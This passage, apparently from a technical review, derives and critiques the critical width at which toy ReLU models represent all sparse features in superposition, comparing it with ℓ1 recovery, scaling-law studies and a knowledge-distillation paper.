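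$$L_{\text{drop}} = pq - p^2\bar v^2 \approx pq,$$

which does not depend on the width.

For a represented feature, the theory assumes that all $r$ represented vectors have the same length and that the interference is Gaussian with the smallest possible variance. On average $kr/n$ represented features are active, so when $m$ is much smaller than $r$, this variance is

$$\sigma_\eta^2 \approx \frac{kr}{n}\cdot\frac{q}{m}.$$

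The bias sets a threshold of $\beta\sigma_\eta$, which keeps most of the interference out of the inactive outputs. As in the pentagon, longer vectors only partly offset what the bias subtracts from active features, because they overcorrect large values and undercorrect small ones. The remaining error on an active feature is about $\beta^2\sigma_\eta^2\,\sigma_v^2/q$.

Inactive features are $n/k$ times as common as active ones, so the best threshold is high, with $\beta \approx \sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$. At that level the leakage through inactive outputs is comparatively small, and the cost of a represented feature is

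$$L_{\text{rep}} \approx p\cdot 2\ln\frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{\sigma_v^2}{q}\cdot\sigma_\eta^2 = \frac{2\sigma_v^2\,p^2 r}{m}\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

Summed over all features, the loss is $rL_{\text{rep}} + (n-r)L_{\text{drop}}$. Since $L_{\text{rep}}$ is itself proportional to $r$, adding one more feature costs $2L_{\text{rep}}$. Half of this is the new feature's own error, and the other half is the interference it adds to all the others. The model gains from adding features as long as $2L_{\text{rep}}$ is below $pq$. This is still true for the last feature, at $r = n$, if the width is at least

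$$m_c \approx \frac{4\sigma_v^2}{\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2}\;k\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

For values uniform between 0 and 2, the fraction equals 1, so the common example has a predicted critical width of 265.

Experiments support the logarithm, but the constant in front of $k\ln(n/k)$ is less reliable. When Guo and colleagues varied the average number of active features and divided the width by $k\ln(n/k)$, the transitions in their trained models fell at about the same point.

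### Correcting the constant

At a width of 265, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.50 and $\beta$ is 3.26, so the threshold is 1.63. The derivation assumes that the ReLU hardly ever sets an active feature's output to zero, but without interference a threshold of 1.63 would zero the output of four in five active features. Making features rarer does not remove the problem, because the squared threshold at the predicted critical width is $q^2/(2\sigma_v^2)$ for any value of $n/k$.

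Keeping the threshold $\theta$ in the calculation changes the constant. When $n/k$ is very large, the interference is small compared with $\theta$. An active feature with value $v$ then gives an output proportional to $\max(v-\theta, 0)$, and inactive features give almost nothing. With the best vector length, representing a feature reduces the loss by $pS(\theta)$, where

$$S(\theta) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[v\max(v-\theta,0)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\max(v-\theta,0)^2]}.$$

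Since $\theta^2 = 2\sigma_\eta^2\ln(n/k)$ and the interference variance is proportional to $r/m$, the number of represented features is proportional to $m\theta^2$. The total saving is therefore proportional to $m\theta^2S(\theta)$, and the best $\theta$ is the same at every width below the critical one. A wider model uses its extra room to represent more features, and the threshold starts to fall only when none are left to add. That happens at

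$$m_c \approx \frac{2q}{\theta^2}\,k\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

For values uniform between 0 and 2, the best threshold is 1.43, the constant is 1.30 and the critical width is about 344. If all active values are 1, the best threshold is 1, the constant is 2 and the critical width is about 530.

Solving the Gaussian approximation numerically, without assuming that $n/k$ is very large, gives similar figures.

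| Width for the common example | Values uniform between 0 and 2 | All values equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 boundary, random matrix | 307 | 307 |
| Critical width, closed formula | 265 | 0 |
| Critical width, Gaussian approximation solved numerically | about 340 | about 550 |

For uniform values, Guo and colleagues treat their trained models as representing all the features at widths of 350 and above, which agrees well with the numerical solution. The constant-threshold argument is less accurate for very narrow models. It implies that the ratio $r/m$ is constant below the critical width, but in the trained models the ratio peaks near the transition. At a width of 10, a model that represents a few hundred features usually has only one or two of them active at once, so the interference is far from Gaussian.

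### How far the match with ℓ1 minimisation goes

The ℓ1 boundary stays at 307 whatever the active values are, while the critical width depends heavily on them, so the closeness of the two widths, 307 and 350, need not reflect a common cause. In trained models with 16 active features on average, the critical width fell as the values became more varied. The closed formula predicts the opposite. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it misses this trend, although their approximation captures it when solved numerically.

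Varied values help because the model can represent mainly the large ones. Only 28% of values uniform between 0 and 2 exceed a threshold of 1.43, but they account for 63% of the total squared value. The model can therefore use a high threshold, which lets it tolerate more interference and represent every feature at a smaller width. When all values equal 1, a threshold above 1 would suppress every active feature.

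The loss does not fall to zero at the critical width either. In the Gaussian approximation, a model of width 350 has 51% of the loss it would have if it dropped every feature. This share falls to 36% at width 500, 16% at 1,000 and 7% at 2,000. The trained losses are slightly lower because the approximation overestimates how much interference passes the threshold. By contrast, ℓ1 minimisation recovers nearly all the inputs exactly at width 400.

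Well above the critical width, the average loss per feature is approximately

$$L \approx \frac{2\sigma_v^2k^2}{nm}\ln\frac{n}{k},$$

so it falls as $1/m$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Apart from the logarithm, it grows as the square of the number of active features, because more active features mean both more readouts to get wrong and more interference on each. Well below the critical width, dropped features dominate and the loss grows in proportion to $k$. The trained models follow both patterns.

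Unequal firing rates also separate the two boundaries. Guo and colleagues made the probability that feature $i$ is active proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, with an average of 10 active features. The critical width rose with $\epsilon$. Representing a rare feature reduces the loss only slightly, but its output is exposed to interference whenever the feature is inactive, which is nearly always. It therefore needs an even higher threshold, and the model represents it last. Unequal rates do not change the boundary for ordinary ℓ1 minimisation, and weighting the ℓ1 norm suitably lowers it.

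The same inequality in feature rates lowers the loss. In trained models, frequent features get more room and therefore less interference, so they need shorter vectors and less negative biases. If the rates become too unequal, the transition disappears. With $\epsilon = 2$ and one active feature on average, vector length varies continuously from common to rare features, with no gap between represented and dropped ones.

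When Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more from input to input, keeping its mean at 20, the critical width rose. ℓ1 minimisation also needs more width for reliable recovery on such data, so in this respect the two boundaries move in the same direction.

### Why both widths contain the same logarithm

Guo and colleagues point out that their scaling, $k\ln(n/k)$, is also the classical scaling for recovering sparse vectors. They offer a second interpretation, based on work by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, that full representation stops being worthwhile at the width where a single threshold step can no longer decode a fixed set of feature vectors.

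This description works well when all active values are equal. The critical width is then $2k\ln(n/k)$ to leading order, the same width at which a threshold step identifies all but a fixed fraction of the active features. In both cases, the threshold needed to suppress interference has reached the level of the active values. The match does not extend to exact support recovery, which needs about 2,100 dimensions for a 50% success rate in the common example.

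The interpretation works less well when the active values vary. If they range from 0 to 2, a threshold step does not reliably find the whole support at any width below $n$. The trained model nevertheless represents every feature at a width of 350, where its threshold is still above about half of the active values. The model is trained only to reduce the average squared error, and representing a feature reduces that error even if the model detects only the feature's larger values.

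The logarithm has the same source in ℓ1 minimisation and the toy model. Both must keep thousands of inactive features at zero despite Gaussian interference. If $n/k$ is large, this requires a threshold of about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$ standard deviations, which introduces an error on each of the $k$ active features. Above a width of 307, message passing removes both the error and the interference over many passes, but the toy model makes only one pass. The critical width is the width at which accepting the resulting error becomes better than dropping the last feature.

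The shared scaling is therefore not a coincidence, but how close the two widths are in the common example depends on the chosen distribution of active values. The theory is also limited because Guo and colleagues assume that features correspond to directions, treat interference as Gaussian, and study only one architecture and one loss function.

### Loss that falls as one over the width

Cowsik and colleagues had already solved a closely related model for many equally important features. Their model uses separate matrices for compression and readout, and its active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As they increased the number of features to 8,192, the features in the trained models became increasingly alike. Each had nearly the same bias, amount of interference and direct contribution to its own output.

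To check that nothing else mattered, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand from rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1. Its pattern resembles a Persian rug, which gave the paper its name. This matrix has the lowest possible interference variance. After they tuned its overall scale and a common bias, its loss matched that of the trained models. The individual overlaps therefore hardly affect the loss when there are thousands of features.

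When features are rare, the loss per feature in this solution is about $p/3$ if $m/n$ is much smaller than $p$. If $m/n$ is much larger than $p$, the loss is of order $p^2n/m$, up to logarithmic factors. The loss therefore shifts between these two forms when $m$ is comparable to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is where Guo and colleagues find their transition.

The limit on decoders that treat each reading separately holds even if the decoder knows which features are active. The error in the values alone is still of order $p^2n/m$, so estimating the values is a larger obstacle for these decoders than identifying the active features.

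Cowsik and colleagues' solution agrees with the theory of Guo and colleagues above the critical width but not below it, because a solution that treats all features alike cannot represent some and drop others. Cowsik and colleagues saw features treated unevenly in models with 128 features when both $p$ and $m/n$ were small, but they attributed this to the models' small size, and the effect faded as they added features. Guo and colleagues still find two distinct groups with 10,000 features. The models and training procedures differ, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

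*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how the loss depends on width when some features are much more common than others. The researchers controlled superposition directly with an added training term. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the feature vectors, left many features unrepresented. Reversing its effect so that it pushed every vector towards length 1 produced strong superposition, with all features represented.

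In the first regime, the loss came mainly from dropped features and depended on their frequencies. If the frequency of feature $i$ was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the loss fell roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For other frequency distributions, it did not follow a power law. In the second regime, the loss fell approximately as $1/m$ for many frequency distributions, because the mean squared overlap between feature vectors is about $1/m$. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very unequal, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. The added term determines which regime occurs, whereas the models of Guo and colleagues have no such term and move to full representation as the width grows.

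In a related model from *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the final loss falls with width $m$ as about $m^{-1.3}$. The exponent thus depends somewhat on the setup, but the error doesn't suddenly disappear at any width under either this power law or a $1/m$ curve.

Real language models show a similar trend. Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted a constant for each family and dataset, the loss fell with width $m$ as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The vectors these models use to predict words had mean squared overlaps of roughly $1/m$.

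This agrees with superposition but is weak evidence that superposition is the cause. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues note that other theories also predict a loss proportional to $1/m$, for example when independent errors from many parameters average out. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) tried to separate the effects by fitting a formula with terms for training time, width and depth. The formula also fit losses from the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. But they fixed the exponents in advance, and describe the width and depth results from Pythia as less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes.

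### A critical width for distilled language models

A direct test in a language model would be to look for a width at which features start to drop out. Sarkar and Deka (2026) looked for one in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* using distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Narrow students often stop improving while they still differ from the teacher. Sarkar and Deka propose that the remaining loss comes from teacher features that do not fit into the student's width.

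They assume that a student of width $m$ can represent at most

$$\frac{m}{p\ln(1/p)}$$

features, starting with the most important. The critical width for $n$ features is then $np\ln(1/p) = k\ln(n/k)$, as in the closed formula for uniform values between 0 and 2. The predicted minimum loss, or loss floor, is the sum of the importance-weighted squared values of all the features left out.

The paper attributes this capacity to compressed sensing, but sets the constant in front of the scaling to 1. The resulting expression is wrong for dense features, because it allows at least 2.7 features per dimension for every $p$, and infinitely many as $p$ approaches 1. The calculation also assumes that represented features have no error. In the model of Guo and colleagues, the loss at the critical width comes entirely from represented features and is still about half the loss from dropping every feature.

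Sarkar and Deka first tested their formula on ReLU toy models with 10 to 40 features and up to 10 dimensions. The predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked the settings well. Its absolute values are less convincing. In their theorem, the predicted floor is a lower bound on the loss, but when they discuss the toy results, they say that the formula overestimates the floors and call it an upper bound.

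The teacher in the language-model test was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. A sparse autoencoder trained on its middle layer found 28,665 features in use, with about 218 active at a time. These counts give a critical width of 1,065, and two other layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. The result is sensitive to the constant used. For the middle-layer counts, the ℓ1 formula for non-negative values gives about 1,220, and the corrected constants for the toy model give about 1,390 for uniform values and 2,130 for equal ones, assuming equally frequent features. All of these figures also assume that the autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses.

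Sarkar and Deka trained five students, each as deep as the teacher. The loss is the difference that remains between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training, in nats per token.

| Student width | Measured loss | Predicted floor before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 0.0795 |
| 256 | 1.008 | 0.0400 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 0.0111 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.0016 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 | 0.0001 |

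The two columns are in different units, so Sarkar and Deka multiply the predictions by a fitted factor of 8.97 and add a constant of 0.623. The adjusted predictions account for 99.3% of the variance in the measured losses. Without the constant, the fit fails completely. Sarkar and Deka interpret the constant as a loss that does not depend on width, and support this with the loss of 0.586 for the student as wide as the teacher.

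Five points are too few to establish that interpretation. The paper also fits a power law with no critical width, which accounts for 99.8% of the variance and has a constant of only 0.13. Even a $1/m$ curve plus a constant accounts for about 98%. The fit based on dropped features is also poor near the supposed boundary. Between widths of 768 and 1,024, the measured loss fell by 0.066, but the rescaled prediction fell by only 0.013.

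Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers on the students' activations to detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. Even at a width of 128, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point on average. They conclude that narrow students keep broad concepts and lose thousands of finer features. This conclusion remains a hypothesis because the classifiers did not test any finer features.

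Guo and colleagues cite the experiment as consistent with their transition, but all five students are narrower than the predicted critical width, so the data cannot show a change at that width. A stronger test would use a teacher whose predicted critical width lies well within the range of student widths, and check whether individual features disappear in students narrower than the critical width.
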